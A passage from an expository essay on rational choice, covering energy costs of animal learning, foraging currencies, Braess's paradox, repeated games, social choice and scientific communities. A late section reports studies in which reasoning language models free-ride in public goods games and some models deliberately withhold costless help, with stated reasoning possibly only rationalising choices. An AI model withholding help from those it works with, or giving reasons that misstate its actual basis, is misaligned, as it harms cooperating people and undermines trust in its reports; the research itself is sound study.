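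Experiments on fruit flies come closer to testing the third premise, because they measured survival. Plaçais and Preat, in *To Favor Survival Under Food Shortage, the Brain Disables Costly Memory*, trained flies to associate an odour with electric shocks. After several training sessions with rests between them, well-fed flies form a long-term memory that requires new protein. Flies starved for 21 hours still remembered the odour a day later, but a drug that blocks protein production weakened memory only in the fed flies. The starved flies had formed a different kind of memory, which uses less energy and fades sooner.

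The researchers then made starving flies form the energy-intensive kind of memory. They had bred the flies so that warm air would switch on the neurons that normally start this process, and they warmed the flies after each training session. Without food or water, these flies died about 30 per cent sooner than flies that had the same training and warming but whose neurons did not respond to warmth, with 36 flies in each group. Switching on the neurons made no difference to survival in untrained flies, or in flies that received the odours and shocks separately and so had nothing to learn.

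Better memory shortened these flies' lives, but they had no use for it while they starved, so the experiment measured only the harm of remembering and not its possible benefit. A wild fly whose memory helps it avoid a predator might gain more than it loses. *Reinforcement learning when your life depends on it* treats learning as using energy now for a later benefit, which may or may not be worthwhile depending on the animal's energy reserve.

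Starvation doesn't shut down every lasting memory. Plaçais and Preat point out that hungry flies readily form long-term memories of odours that lead to sugar, and suggest that the meal provides more energy than forming the memory uses. In the same issue of *Science*, Hirano and colleagues reported that fasting can help flies form long-term memories. National Geographic's *starving flies must shut down memories or die* finds the details of the two studies hard to reconcile, but concludes that both show flies prioritising different memories depending on how hungry they are. More recently, *Glia fuel neurons with locally synthesized ketone bodies to sustain memory* described an aversive memory that starved flies keep for 24 hours after training sessions without rests between them, with neurons using fuel from neighbouring cells.

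### Guppies with larger brains

Breeding experiments can test whether a larger brain is worth the energy it uses. Alexander Kotrschal's group bred guppies for large or small brains relative to body size, and after two generations the brain sizes differed by about 9 per cent. They trained females to find food beside a card with either two or four symbols on it, then removed the food and recorded which card each fish swam to first. The large-brained females did better. According to Scientific American, the large-brained fish produced 19 per cent fewer offspring, and their guts were smaller, by 20 per cent in males and 8 per cent in females.

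Susan Healy and Candy Rowe suggested other explanations for the learning result. The large-brained fish might have been hungrier and so had more practice, might have preferred four symbols from the start, or might have noticed visual signs more readily. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013), in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*, reply that all the fish ate every day during training, and that a separate test of 24 females found no significant difference in how readily they fed. Untrained fish from the same lines showed no significant preference linked to brain size. These answers make the other explanations less likely, though a test on 24 fish could easily miss a small difference in appetite.

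Later results are mixed. Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014), in *A larger brain confers a benefit*, found that large-brained males were faster to learn the way through a maze to a female. But *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* found no such link when 96 females from the seventh generation had to keep relearning which of two options brought a reward.

Whether a larger brain is better for a guppy depends on where it lives. *Large brains, short life* found that in safe tanks with plenty of food, large-brained guppies had 22 per cent shorter lives. *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* found that among predators, large-brained females had a survival advantage of 13.5 per cent, while large-brained males had none. The smaller guts and broods fit the idea of a single energy budget, but the original experiment did not measure the fish's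 energy use. Leslie Aiello, who helped to propose that smaller guts offset the energy used by large brains, told National Geographic that she was wary of extending the result beyond guppies.

An animal such as a guppy doesn't choose its brain, so the breeding experiments compare architectures rather than actions. They bear on the best action only indirectly, by showing that an architecture that scores higher on a task can leave the animal with fewer offspring or a shorter life.

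### Choosing a currency

To say whether an animal uses its energy well, biologists have to decide what quantity it is trying to maximise, which they call the currency. Two natural candidates are net energy gained per second and net energy gained per joule used, and they can rank the same actions differently.

| | Trip A | Trip B |
|---|---|---|
| Energy gained | 100 J | 60 J |
| Energy spent | 20 J | 6 J |
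| Time | 40 s | 36 s |
| Net gain per second | 2 J | 1.5 J |
| Net gain per joule spent | 4 J | 9 J |

Trip A brings in energy faster, but trip B gains more per joule spent. Which is better depends on whether time or energy runs out first. An animal with 360 seconds to forage and plenty of energy can make nine A trips, for a net gain of 720 joules, or ten B trips, for 540. If it has 120 joules to spend and plenty of time, it can make six A trips, for a net gain of 480 joules, or twenty B trips, for 1,080.

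If both limits apply at once, neither currency gives the best plan. Six A trips still bring in 480 joules, and the ten B trips that the time limit allows bring in 540. A mix of four A trips and five B trips brings in 590, using 110 joules and 340 seconds. Each currency is a shortcut that works when one particular resource is scarce.

### Honeybees that go home early

Honeybees often fly home with a partly filled crop, the sac in which they carry nectar, even when the flowers still have plenty. This looks like a mistake if bees maximise the energy they gain per second, since the flight home takes about as long with half a load. Schmid-Hempel, Kacelnik and Houston (1985), in *Honeybees maximize efficiency by not filling their crop*, tested whether maximising the energy gained per joule spent would explain the behaviour better.

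Researchers trained twelve bees to visit three artificial flowers 30 metres from the hive. Each flower held a small drop of sugar solution, which the researchers replaced after every visit. A sliding cover controlled how long a bee had to fly before it could land on the next flower, from about 4 seconds for some bees to 50 for others. A bee's crop holds about 55 drops. Each milligram of load raises the energy a bee uses in flight by about 1 per cent, so every drop it collects increases the energy it uses on the rest of the trip.

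With 20 seconds between flowers, a bee should fill its crop with 55 drops to maximise energy gained per second, but leave after 19 to maximise energy gained per joule spent. Putting the paper's measurements into its equations gives a round trip of about 34 minutes for the full load, including time in the hive, and a delivery rate of 0.245 joules per second. The smaller load takes about 14 minutes and delivers 0.20 joules per second, 19 per cent less, but it returns 9.9 joules for each joule spent instead of 8.7.

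The bees' loads were close to the efficiency model's predictions. When Schmid-Hempel and colleagues made a separate prediction for each bee, the loads did not differ significantly from the efficiency model's predictions, whereas the rate model clearly failed. The efficiency model still fitted better after they doubled or halved their estimates of the bees' energy use. But loads varied less between bees than the model predicted, and with only twelve bees the researchers could have missed a modest error.

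The proposed reason for maximising efficiency is that a worker bee can do only a limited amount of flying in her lifetime. Earlier research had found that a bee's flight muscles lose their capacity with use, so the energy she uses in flight permanently reduces how much more she can fly, while idle time does not. If the hive can raise only a limited number of workers in a season, it collects more when each of them uses her flight energy efficiently.

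Josué Núñez had suggested instead that bees come home early to exchange information about food sources. *Changes in the metabolic rate of the foraging honeybee* challenges the energy calculation, reporting that bees with equal loads used more energy when the food source was richer. It concludes that the weight of the load does not determine how much energy foraging takes, and that the efficiency hypothesis "loses support". If that is right, the model's good fit may be partly a coincidence, because the model predicts small loads on the assumption that carrying more nectar takes more energy.

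### Can a currency justify any behaviour?

When the bees in the honeybee study failed to maximise energy per second, researchers proposed another quantity that they did maximise. Researchers can always find such a quantity, whatever an animal does. If a bee leaves after 30 flowers, we can assign a utility of 1 to leaving after 30 flowers and 0 to everything else, and the bee counts as behaving perfectly. The claim that an animal takes the best action is then uninformative, because no behaviour could count against it.

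Modellers reply that they fix the currency first and then predict what the animal will do in conditions they haven't yet observed. Higginson and Gilbert (2004) describe this as the purpose of currencies. Suppose an experimenter adds a 20-second wait to trip A, during which the animal uses no energy. Its net gain per second falls to 80/60, or 1.33 joules, so an animal that maximises energy per second should switch to B, while one that maximises efficiency should keep taking B. Suppose instead that the experimenter attaches a weight that raises the energy used on trip B from 6 joules to 15. The return per joule on B falls to 3, so the efficient animal should switch to A, while the other should keep taking A. If an animal's choices fit neither model's predictions, both models are wrong about that animal.

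The reply is fair for the honeybees. Both models predicted how the load should change as the flowers got further apart, using energy costs that the researchers took from other studies rather than fitting them to the bees' loads. The evidence that flying wears bees out was also independent of how much nectar they carried. Kacelnik, Houston and Schmid-Hempel (1986), in *Central-place foraging in honey bees*, later examined the effects of travel time and nectar flow. However, biologists already knew about part-filled crops when they proposed the efficiency model. Efficiency did better than rate in the 1985 study, but the study compared only those two currencies, and a third might do better than both.

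A currency that predicts behaviour well can still be useless for grading it. If researchers compare several currencies and keep the one that best fits the bees' behaviour, they learn something about bees, but the bees' high score isn't evidence of intelligence, because the researchers chose the currency for that score. The slow and careful participants in the speed–accuracy experiments raised the same problem. To grade an agent, one must choose the utility function for a reason that doesn't depend on what the agent did. Survival and reproduction could provide such a reason for animals, though the guppies show how much the verdict would then depend on the environment. A machine's designer or user can state the currency in advance.

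### Performance per watt

Engineers have started to measure the performance of language models relative to the energy they use. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) divides a system's accuracy on a set of tasks by the power it draws, to compare models and chips that run on personal computers. This efficiency rose 5.3-fold between 2023 and 2025 as both models and chips improved, but chips in large commercial systems were still 1.5 times as efficient as local ones. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) inverts the ratio and relates it to the minimum energy that physics requires for a computation.

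Dividing by power can easily change which system comes first. Take three invented systems that answer multiple-choice questions with four options.

| System | Accuracy | Power | Time per question | Accuracy per watt | Correct answers per kilojoule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 90% | 300 W | 2 s | 0.003 | 1.5 |
| Small | 70% | 35 W | 30 s | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| Random guesser | 25% | 0.1 W | 1 s | 2.5 | 2,500 |

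The large system is the most accurate. The small one is more accurate per watt but less accurate per kilojoule, because a watt is a joule per second and the small system runs for fifteen times as long. The random guesser scores higher than both on either ratio, although nobody would call it the most intelligent. Anyone choosing a system by such a ratio therefore has to set a minimum accuracy first, and know whether the limit is on power, as in a laptop that overheats, or on energy, as in one that runs on a battery.

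## When each member's best action leaves the group worse off

A robot with perfect senses, unlimited memory, instant calculation and endless energy would have none of the limits discussed so far. But in a group of such robots, each can take its best action and all of them can still end up worse off than they could have been.

### Four players with ten tokens each

Economists study this conflict with public goods games. Suppose four players each have 10 tokens and decide, without knowing what the others will do, how many to put into a common pot. They keep the rest. Each token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to every player, including any who contributed nothing. A player who contributes one token therefore gets 0.4 back, while the other three get 1.2 between them.

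| Other players who contribute all 10 tokens | Payoff from keeping 10 | Payoff from contributing 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 1 | 14 | 8 |
| 2 | 18 | 12 |
| 3 | 22 | 16 |

Keeping the tokens earns 6 more in every row, so it is the best action whatever the others do. But if all four players keep their tokens, they have 10 each, instead of the 16 each they would have if they all contributed. Everyone keeping their tokens is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no player can gain by changing only their own choice.

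In general, suppose there are *N* players with *e* tokens each, player *i* contributes *c<sub>i</sub>*, and the experimenter multiplies the pot by α and divides it equally. Player *i* then receives

$$\pi_i = (e - c_i) + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} c_j$$

A contributed token returns α/*N* to its owner and α to the group, so the conflict arises whenever α is more than 1 but less than *N*. In the example, α is 1.6 and *N* is 4. The two robots at the gate faced the same conflict, with two options each.

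Players can also harm the group by taking too much. In a common-pool game such as the one in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), players harvest from a shared stock that regrows. If everybody takes freely for one round, they permanently destroy even a full stock.

### A free road that slows every driver

The mathematician Dietrich Braess discovered in 1968 that a new road can make every journey longer. Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End each morning through either A or B. The roads from Start to A and from B to End are narrow, and each takes *T*/100 minutes when *T* drivers use it. The roads from Start to B and from A to End are wide and always take 45 minutes. The drivers split evenly between the two routes, so every journey takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

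The city then opens a link from A to B that takes no time to cross. A driver can now reach B through A in at most 40 minutes, even if all 4,000 drivers use the narrow road, while the direct road takes 45. From A, crossing to B and taking the other narrow road is also quicker than taking the wide one. So each driver's best route is Start–A–B–End, whatever the others do. When they all take it, every journey lasts 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. Heidelberg University's *Braess's Paradox as a Routing Problem* confirms that a driver who alone returned to an old route would need 85.

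An authority that assigned the routes could bring the average journey slightly below 65 minutes by sending 500 drivers over the link and 1,750 along each of the old routes. The link users would take 45 minutes and the others 67.5, for an average of 64.7. But 3,500 drivers would then have longer journeys than before the link opened, so whether this is best for the group depends on how one defines the group's good.

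The price of anarchy measures how much a group loses when its members choose for themselves. It is the total time at equilibrium (the worst equilibrium, if there are several) divided by the smallest possible total. For the 4,000 drivers it is 80/64.7, or about 1.24. Roughgarden and Tardos (2001) proved in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* that it never exceeds 4/3 if the time on each road is a linear function of the traffic, as it is here. This limit can't be lowered, because the ratio would be exactly 4/3 if the wide roads took 40 minutes instead of 45. The drivers would still take 80 minutes at equilibrium, but the best possible average would be 60.

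If delays don't have to be linear, the price of anarchy has no upper limit. Suppose one road always takes an hour, and another takes *x*<sup>100</sup> hours when a fraction *x* of the drivers use it. If everyone takes the second road, it also takes an hour, and nobody gains by switching. If 5 per cent of the drivers took the first road instead, the rest would get through in about 21 seconds, and the average journey would be about one-eighteenth as long. Roughgarden and Tardos did find, however, that drivers who choose their own routes never spend more time in total than an ideal authority would need to route twice as much traffic.

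These results assume that each driver makes up a negligible share of the traffic and knows exactly how long each route takes. Roughgarden and Tardos distinguish the loss caused by poor coordination from the losses caused by limited computing power and incomplete information, which computer scientists measure in other ways. The drivers' extra 15 minutes come from poor coordination, so better sensors and faster computers wouldn't eliminate them.

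### Games with several stable outcomes

In the token game and on the road network, a player can identify the best action without predicting what others will do, but this is often impossible. In the stag hunt, two hunters separately choose between hunting a stag and hunting a hare. If both choose the stag, they catch it and get 4 each. A hunter who chooses a hare always gets 3, and one who chooses the stag alone gets nothing.

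If a hunter thinks the other will hunt the stag with probability *p*, hunting the stag has an expected payoff of 4*p* and hunting hares has a payoff of 3, so the stag is the better choice when *p* is more than 3/4. It is an equilibrium for both to hunt the stag, and also for both to hunt hares.

The formula for perfect rationality gives each hunter a best action once the hunter has a value for *p*. But *p* depends on what the other hunter expects, which depends on what the other thinks the first hunter expects. If two hunters each expect the other to hunt hares, both will hunt hares and both predictions will be correct. Another pair with the same payoffs and equally good reasoning may catch the stag every day.

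A game can have very many equilibria. Suppose the four players with 10 tokens each receive a bonus of 15 each if their contributions reach 20, and lose whatever they contributed if they don't. No player can reach 20 alone, so it is an equilibrium for everyone to give nothing. So is any set of contributions that adds up to exactly 20, because nobody would give up a bonus of 15 to save 10 tokens or fewer. In whole tokens, there are 891 ways to reach exactly 20. In one, each player gives 5 and ends up with 20. In another, two players give everything and end up with 15, while the other two give nothing and end up with 25.

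*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), which tests language models in a game of this type, notes that the risk of a shared loss can turn a trap in which everyone defects into a coordination problem. The players then have to settle on the same equilibrium, though nobody has to make a sacrifice for the others. If they can't communicate, finding a good joint plan may also be intractable, as it was for the two robots with flags.

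### How limited memory can help

Suppose the two robots will meet at the gate on exactly 100 mornings, and both know it. On the last morning, pushing in can have no later consequences, so each robot pushes in. Nothing they do on the 99th morning can change that, so they push in on the 99th too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier morning, back to the first. Each robot spends 2,500 minutes at the gate, when it could have spent 1,500.

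Neyman points out in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* that every equilibrium of a prisoner's dilemma repeated a known number of times has this outcome, yet people in experiments sometimes cooperate. To explain this, he still assumes that players maximise their own payoffs, but he limits their memory. Each player is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Each state specifies an action, and a rule determines the next state from the current state and the other player's last move. Tit-for-tat, which queues on the first morning and then copies whatever the other robot did last, needs only two states.

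If both robots play tit-for-tat, they queue every morning. Pushing in once saves a robot 5 minutes, but the other robot then pushes in the next morning, and the first robot loses 15. The only change that saves time overall is to queue for 99 mornings and push in on the last, which requires a machine that can count the mornings. As long as the other robot queues, the machine gets the same input every day, so if it ever returns to an earlier state it will repeat the same cycle for ever. It therefore needs 100 states. If every machine must have at least 2 states and fewer than 100, neither robot can improve on tit-for-tat, so queuing every morning is an equilibrium. *Rationality and Complexity*, a set of University of Illinois lecture slides, poses the general version of this restriction, for a game of any length.

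The theorem in Neyman's *Bounded Complexity Justifies Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1985) goes further, because it also covers machines with many more states than the game has rounds. For any positive whole number *k*, it applies to machines with between *T*<sup>1/*k*</sup> and *T*<sup>*k*</sup> states, where *T* is the number of rounds. If *T* is large enough, the game has an equilibrium in which the players choose their machines at random and the average payoff is within 1/*k* of the payoff from full cooperation. With *k* = 3 and 1,000 rounds, for example, the limits would be 10 states and a billion, though 1,000 rounds may be too few for the theorem to apply.

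A machine with a billion states could easily count to 1,000. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* explains how such proofs usually prevent this. The players follow a pattern of moves so complicated that a machine needs all its states to keep up and has none left for counting. But according to the paper, the pattern collapses as soon as there is any noise, such as one player misreading a move.

Neyman also gives a more general result for two players, in which the smaller machine may grow with the number of rounds, but more slowly than any exponential function, and the other machine may be any size at least as large. In the prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium payoffs then come arbitrarily close to every achievable pair of average payoffs that gives each player at least as much as constant defection. These pairs include the payoffs from full cooperation, constant defection and many unequal arrangements,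 so limited memory allows cooperation but doesn't guarantee it. If both machines are exponentially large in the number of rounds, the size limit has no effect and the players defect throughout.

The effect also depends on what the players want. In Rubinstein's *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1986), players maximise their average payoff and, where two machines earn the same, prefer the one with fewer states. Cooperation is then no longer a solution, even if the game goes on forever. For example, if both players use tit-for-tat, they always cooperate and never use the state that punishes defection. Each would therefore rather have a one-state machine that always cooperates, but the other player could then defect without being punished.

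Neyman's players still choose their best strategies, but from a smaller set. If one of the gate robots gained a counter while the other kept playing tit-for-tat, the first would save 5 minutes over the 100 mornings, but if both gained unlimited memory and knew it, each would lose 1,000 minutes.

### Language models in public goods games

Since 2025, several researchers have had language models play games like these, and two studies found that models trained to reason at length before answering contributed less. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) told each model that it was in a group of four with 100 points each. It could keep its points or contribute them all. The experimenters would double any contributed points and divide them equally among the four members, so a model got back half a point for each point it contributed. Li and Shirado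 ran each model 100 times and compared four ordinary models with reasoning versions from the same companies.

| Ordinary model | Contributed | Reasoning model | Contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96 of 100 | o1 | 20 of 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100 of 100 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2 of 100 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23 of 100 | DeepSeek-R1 | 0 of 100 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99 of 100 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 93 of 100 |

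They also changed how much a single model reasoned. When GPT-4o had to write out 15 steps of reasoning before deciding, it contributed only 33 per cent of the time. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and then answer again cut its contributions by more than half. These tests are better evidence about reasoning than the comparison between models, whose training may differ in other ways. But Claude's behaviour barely changed when its extended thinking was on, so reasoning doesn't always lead to free-riding.

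Li and Shirado then had groups of four models play ten rounds, without telling them how many rounds there would be. Groups with only GPT-4o models earned 3,932 points on average, compared with 740 for groups with only o1 models. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by keeping its points while GPT-4o contributed. But GPT-4o gradually contributed less in these groups, and groups with more o1 models earned less.

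Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, used a longer game, based on an earlier experiment with people. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every copy received 20 tokens and joined one of two groups, and the experimenters multiplied each group's pot by 1.6 and divided it among the members. In one group, members could also spend tokens to reward or punish others, and each token spent gave the recipient 1 token or took away 3. If everyone contributed everything, each would earn 52 tokens per round, and if nobody contributed, each would earn 40.

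| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.71 | 46.83 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.88 | 41.40 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.34 | 45.71 |
| GPT-4o | 13.71 | 48.07 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.57 | 36.95 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.07 | 41.47 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.28 | 43.71 |
| o1-preview | 9.24 | 43.49 |
| o1-mini | 5.39 | 39.83 |

Each of the five reasoning models contributed less than any of the four ordinary ones. However, o3-mini contributed more at higher reasoning settings, the opposite of what the paper's title suggests. Contributing more also didn't reliably lead to earning more. GPT-4o-mini contributed much more than o1-preview but earned less, and o3-mini on its high setting earned less than it would have if nobody had contributed. Punishments are probably the reason, since each one destroys 4 tokens. The results for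 o1-preview and for o3-mini on high come from a single run each, and the others from five.

Neither study told the models what to maximise. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues left out any goal on purpose, and Li and Shirado said that preferable strategies were "uncertain". So o1 did well if we count its own points in a single round, while GPT-4o did well if we count the group's total. We can't tell from a model's stated reasons which standard it used. Llama-3.3-70B explained contributing all its tokens partly by saying that higher contributions raise its own payoff. But each token it contributes to a group of seven returns only about 0.23 tokens to it, so a player with this goal should keep the token unless the others reward it for contributing.

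Later studies give more reason to doubt that models contribute for the good of the group. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* cites work in which models' contributions can stay the same when the pot returns nothing. In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026), a model wrote that a self-interested player should contribute nothing, then gave $20 of its $100. People usually contribute less as a game goes on, but in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), only one of eleven models did. Seven contributed more at the end than at the start, and three contributed the same amount.

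Memory may also affect cooperation among language models, though not in the way Neyman's theorem describes. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that models cooperate less when they can see more of the game's history. The effect varies by model and game. For example, when Llama-3.3-70B played a public goods game without writing out its reasoning, it contributed at least 99.5 per cent of the time, whether it saw 80 rounds of history or none.

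Models can also fail to cooperate when there is no conflict of interest. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) studied tasks in which models lost nothing by helping others, and found that some withheld help anyway. The researchers analysed 8,807 private thoughts the models wrote before acting. They attribute most of these failures to deliberate strategy rather than misunderstanding, though they accept that a model's stated reasoning may only rationalise its choice. The exception was GPT-4.1-mini, which hardly ever chose to withhold help but did badly because it lacked skill. Self-interest can't justify withholding help in these tasks, as it can justify a player's decision to keep their tokens.

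All the reasoning models in the two 2025 studies date from 2024 or early 2025, so the results may not hold for later models. Li and Shirado also used only English prompts.

### Two optima and two utility functions

Defenders of the strict definition can reply that the token game contains no contradiction, because the best action depends on the goal. A player should keep their tokens if the goal is to maximize their own total, and contribute them if it is to maximize the group's.

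This is logically correct, and the road network example supports it. Roughgarden and Tardos describe an older result that the best routing for the group is an equilibrium if drivers count the delay they cause to others as well as their own travel time. On a narrow road with *T* drivers, one more driver adds 1/100 of a minute to each journey, or *T*/100 minutes in all. A driver who adds this to the *T*/100 minutes of their own journey treats the road as taking 2*T*/100 minutes. Under the authority's plan, each narrow road has 2,250 drivers and so counts as 45 minutes, the same as a wide road. All three routes then count as 90 minutes and nobody has a reason to switch, so with this utility function each driver's best action is also part of the group's best plan.

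But if this reply is right, the definition is incomplete, as the critic charged, because somebody has to say whose utility function counts. A car that takes the link against the authority's plan is badly designed if one company owns all the cars, but makes the rational choice if its driver owns it.

The players in the token game also do badly by their own standards, since each would rather have 16 tokens than 10. Four perfectly rational players each get less of what they want than four players who contribute without thinking. This doesn't refute the strict definition, because no player can choose the outcome in which everyone contributes. Definitions based on success are harder to defend. o1 earned more points than GPT-4o when they shared a group, but groups of o1 earned fewer than groups of GPT-4o. The utility function is the same in both comparisons, so a defender must also specify who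 the other agents are.

The best action may also depend on whether the agents run the same program. The argument for keeping the tokens compares a player's options while holding the others' choices fixed. But if all four players are copies of one deterministic program with the same inputs, they will all contribute the same amount. Each then ends up with 10 tokens if they contribute nothing, 16 if they contribute everything, and an amount in between otherwise. Decision theorists disagree about whether this gives each copy a reason to contribute, since its choice doesn't cause the others' choices. The formula for perfect rationality uses the probability of each course of events if the agent takes a given action. If that probability reflects what the action reveals about the other copies, the formula gives 16 tokens for contributing everything and 10 for keeping everything. If it reflects only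 what the action causes, keeping the tokens is still best.

Giving everyone the same utility function does not solve the stag hunt either. Suppose both hunters now care only about their total catch, which is 8 if both hunt the stag, 6 if both hunt hares, and 3 if they choose differently. A hunter whose partner hunts hares should still hunt hares, because 6 is more than 3. So two hunters with the same goal can each take the best action given what the other does and still catch less than they could have. A defender can correctly answer that the best plan for the pair is to hunt the stag, but this applies "best" to a joint plan that neither hunter can carry out alone.

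## What could count as the best action for a group

The two hunters wanted the same thing, so it was obvious which plan was best for the pair. But members of a group usually want different things. Before anyone can say which action is best for the group, someone has to decide who belongs to it, how long a period to consider, and how to combine the members' interests.

### Three couriers and three opening times

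Suppose Lena, Omar and Ruth share a depot and must agree on a single opening time each day. The table shows each person's utility for each opening time.

| Opening time | Lena | Omar | Ruth | Total | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 1 | 13 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 3 | 12 | 20 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 4 |

A wins a majority vote, because Lena and Omar both like it best. B has the highest total utility. C is best if the aim is to make the worst-off courier as well off as possible. All three rules have serious defenders, and the couriers' utilities alone don't determine which rule to use.

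The answer also depends on who counts as a member of the group. If Ruth is only visiting and her interests don't count, the three rules no longer disagree, because A wins the vote, has the highest total (12) and is best for the worst-off courier (6).

The best action also depends on the period being judged. On any single day, C is best for the worst-off courier. But if the depot opens at A one day and B the next, the couriers get 11, 9 and 13 over the two days, whereas two days of C give them 8 each. Someone who puts the worst-off first should therefore choose C when judging each day separately, and alternate between A and B when judging two days together.

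### Majorities that go round in circles

A majority vote doesn't always produce a winner. Suppose the couriers' preferences change, so that Lena ranks the times A, B, C; Omar ranks them B, C, A; and Ruth ranks them C, A, B. Lena and Ruth prefer A to B, Lena and Omar prefer B to C, and Omar and Ruth prefer C to A. Whichever time they choose, two of the three would rather have a different one. If they vote on two options first and then between the winner and the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides the result.

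The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century. They arise only if someone likes the middle time least. If each of three couriers has a favourite time and likes other times less the further they are from it, there is always a time that no majority would replace.

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that other voting rules also have problems. He considered rules that combine members' rankings of the options into a group ranking, and set four conditions for them.

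1. Whatever rankings the members have, the rule produces a complete ranking for the group, with no cycles.
2. If every member prefers one option to another, so does the group.
3. How the group ranks two options depends only on how the members rank those two.
4. No member is a dictator, whose preference between any two options always becomes the group's.

With three or more options and a finite group of at least two members, no rule meets all four conditions. Majority voting breaks the first condition when it produces a cycle. A points system that gives 2 points for first place and 1 for second avoids cycles but breaks the third condition. Suppose Lena and Omar rank the times A, B, C. If Ruth ranks them B, A, C, then A beats B by 5 points to 4. If she ranks them B, C, A, then A and B tie on 4 points, although nobody has changed their mind about which of the two is better.

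Arrow's theorem, like the hardness proofs, concerns all the cases a rule might have to handle. Many groups have preferences that cause no trouble, but a definition that uses "the best action for the group" also has to cover the groups whose preferences do.

### Adding up utilities

Arrow's rules use only the order in which members rank the options, not how much better B is for Ruth than the alternatives. John Harsanyi used this information in a 1955 theorem. He assumed that each member maximises expected utility when choosing between gambles, that the group does the same, and that the group adopts its members' preference whenever they all agree. He proved that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. With equal weights, the couriers should choose B.

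The main objection is that the members' utilities have no common unit. An observer can work out Ruth's utilities from the gambles she accepts. For example, she is indifferent between getting C for certain and a gamble with a 3/11 chance of B and an 8/11 chance of A, since 3/11 × 12 + 8/11 × 1 = 4. But if we divide all her utilities by ten, they describe the same choices. The totals are then 12.1 for A, 9.2 for B and 8.4 for C, so A becomes the best option. Under the rule that protects the worst-off, the best option changes from C to B, because the lowest utilities are now 0.1 for A, 1.2 for B and 0.4 for C.

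To choose between the two scales, someone has to judge how much a good opening time matters to Ruth compared with Lena, and that can't be worked out from either woman's choices between gambles. Harsanyi thought people could make such comparisons by imagining themselves in each other's place. Parents do something like this when they divide their time between children, though two parents may disagree about the result. If one company owns a fleet of robots, it can set the weights itself. In a group of people, choosing the weights requires a moral judgement, and so does any claim about which action is best for the group.

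### Good scientists in a bad community

A group can also go wrong when its members have the same goal and share everything they learn. *The Independence Thesis*, by Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks, examines whether rational individuals can form irrational groups and whether irrational individuals can form rational ones. In its model, scientists repeatedly choose which theory to test. The results depend partly on chance, and each scientist sees her own results and those of her neighbours in a network. A scientist's method is good if the probability that she tests a best theory approaches one in the long run.

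This standard applies to what scientists do, whatever they believe. A scientist who tested every theory in rotation forever would learn which was best, but she would fail the standard because she would keep testing the bad theories as often as the best one.

One method works well for a scientist working alone. In round *n*, she tests a randomly chosen theory with probability 1/*n*, and otherwise tests the theory with the best results so far. On average, she makes about 7 random picks in 1,000 rounds and 14 in a million. The random picks become rarer but never stop, so a good theory that was unlucky at first will get more chances.

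Suppose she adjusts this method to the amount of evidence she sees. She raises *n* to a power equal to the number of experiments she has observed divided by the number she has performed. On her own, the power is 1 and nothing changes. If three scientists use this method and share all their results, the power is 3, so each picks at random with probability 1/*n*³. After the first round, each makes only about 0.2 more random picks on average, however long the research continues. The chance that none of the three ever makes another is about 53 per cent. If none does, and a better theory failed in the first round while a worse one succeeded, the group never returns to the better theory.

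Conversely, a rule that can fail for a scientist working alone can succeed for a group. Suppose that in round *n* each scientist tests her favourite theory with probability 1/*n*, and otherwise tests whichever theory has the best record. On her own, she may get stuck, because if her favourite succeeds in the first round, she will never test anything else. But if every theory is some scientist's favourite, every theory keeps getting tested. The neighbours of the scientist who favours a best theory gradually learn how good it is and test it more often, then their neighbours do, and eventually the whole network converges on a best theory.

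However, individual and group success don't conflict on every standard. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues also consider methods that succeed whatever the other scientists in the network do, and prove that a group in which everyone uses such methods always succeeds. The proofs concern only the long run, so a community would count as successful even if it took a million years to find the best theory. The model also assumes that the network and each theory's chances of success never change. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues accept that other standards deserve study, but argue that any model at least as complex as theirs would contain similar conflicts between individual and group success.

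### Is it irrational to help others learn?

Rich and Liu (2024), in *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, accept that irrational members can in theory form a rational group, but urge scepticism about claims that this explains a real group's success. They discuss information cascades, in which people copy earlier choices instead of using their own evidence.

Suppose people queue up to guess which of two doors hides a prize. Each has a private hint that is correct two times out of three, and hears the earlier guesses but not the hints behind them. If the first two people both guess the left door, the third should do the same even if her own hint points to the other door, because two hints outweigh one. The fourth person learns nothing new from her guess and so is in the same position, and everyone after that copies too. In a long queue, people end up copying a wrong guess one time in five.

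A late guesser who copies has an 80 per cent chance of being right, compared with 67 per cent for one who relies on a hint alone. But if 101 people all followed their own hints, the majority would be right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. So the group benefits from members who seem to give too much weight to their own evidence.

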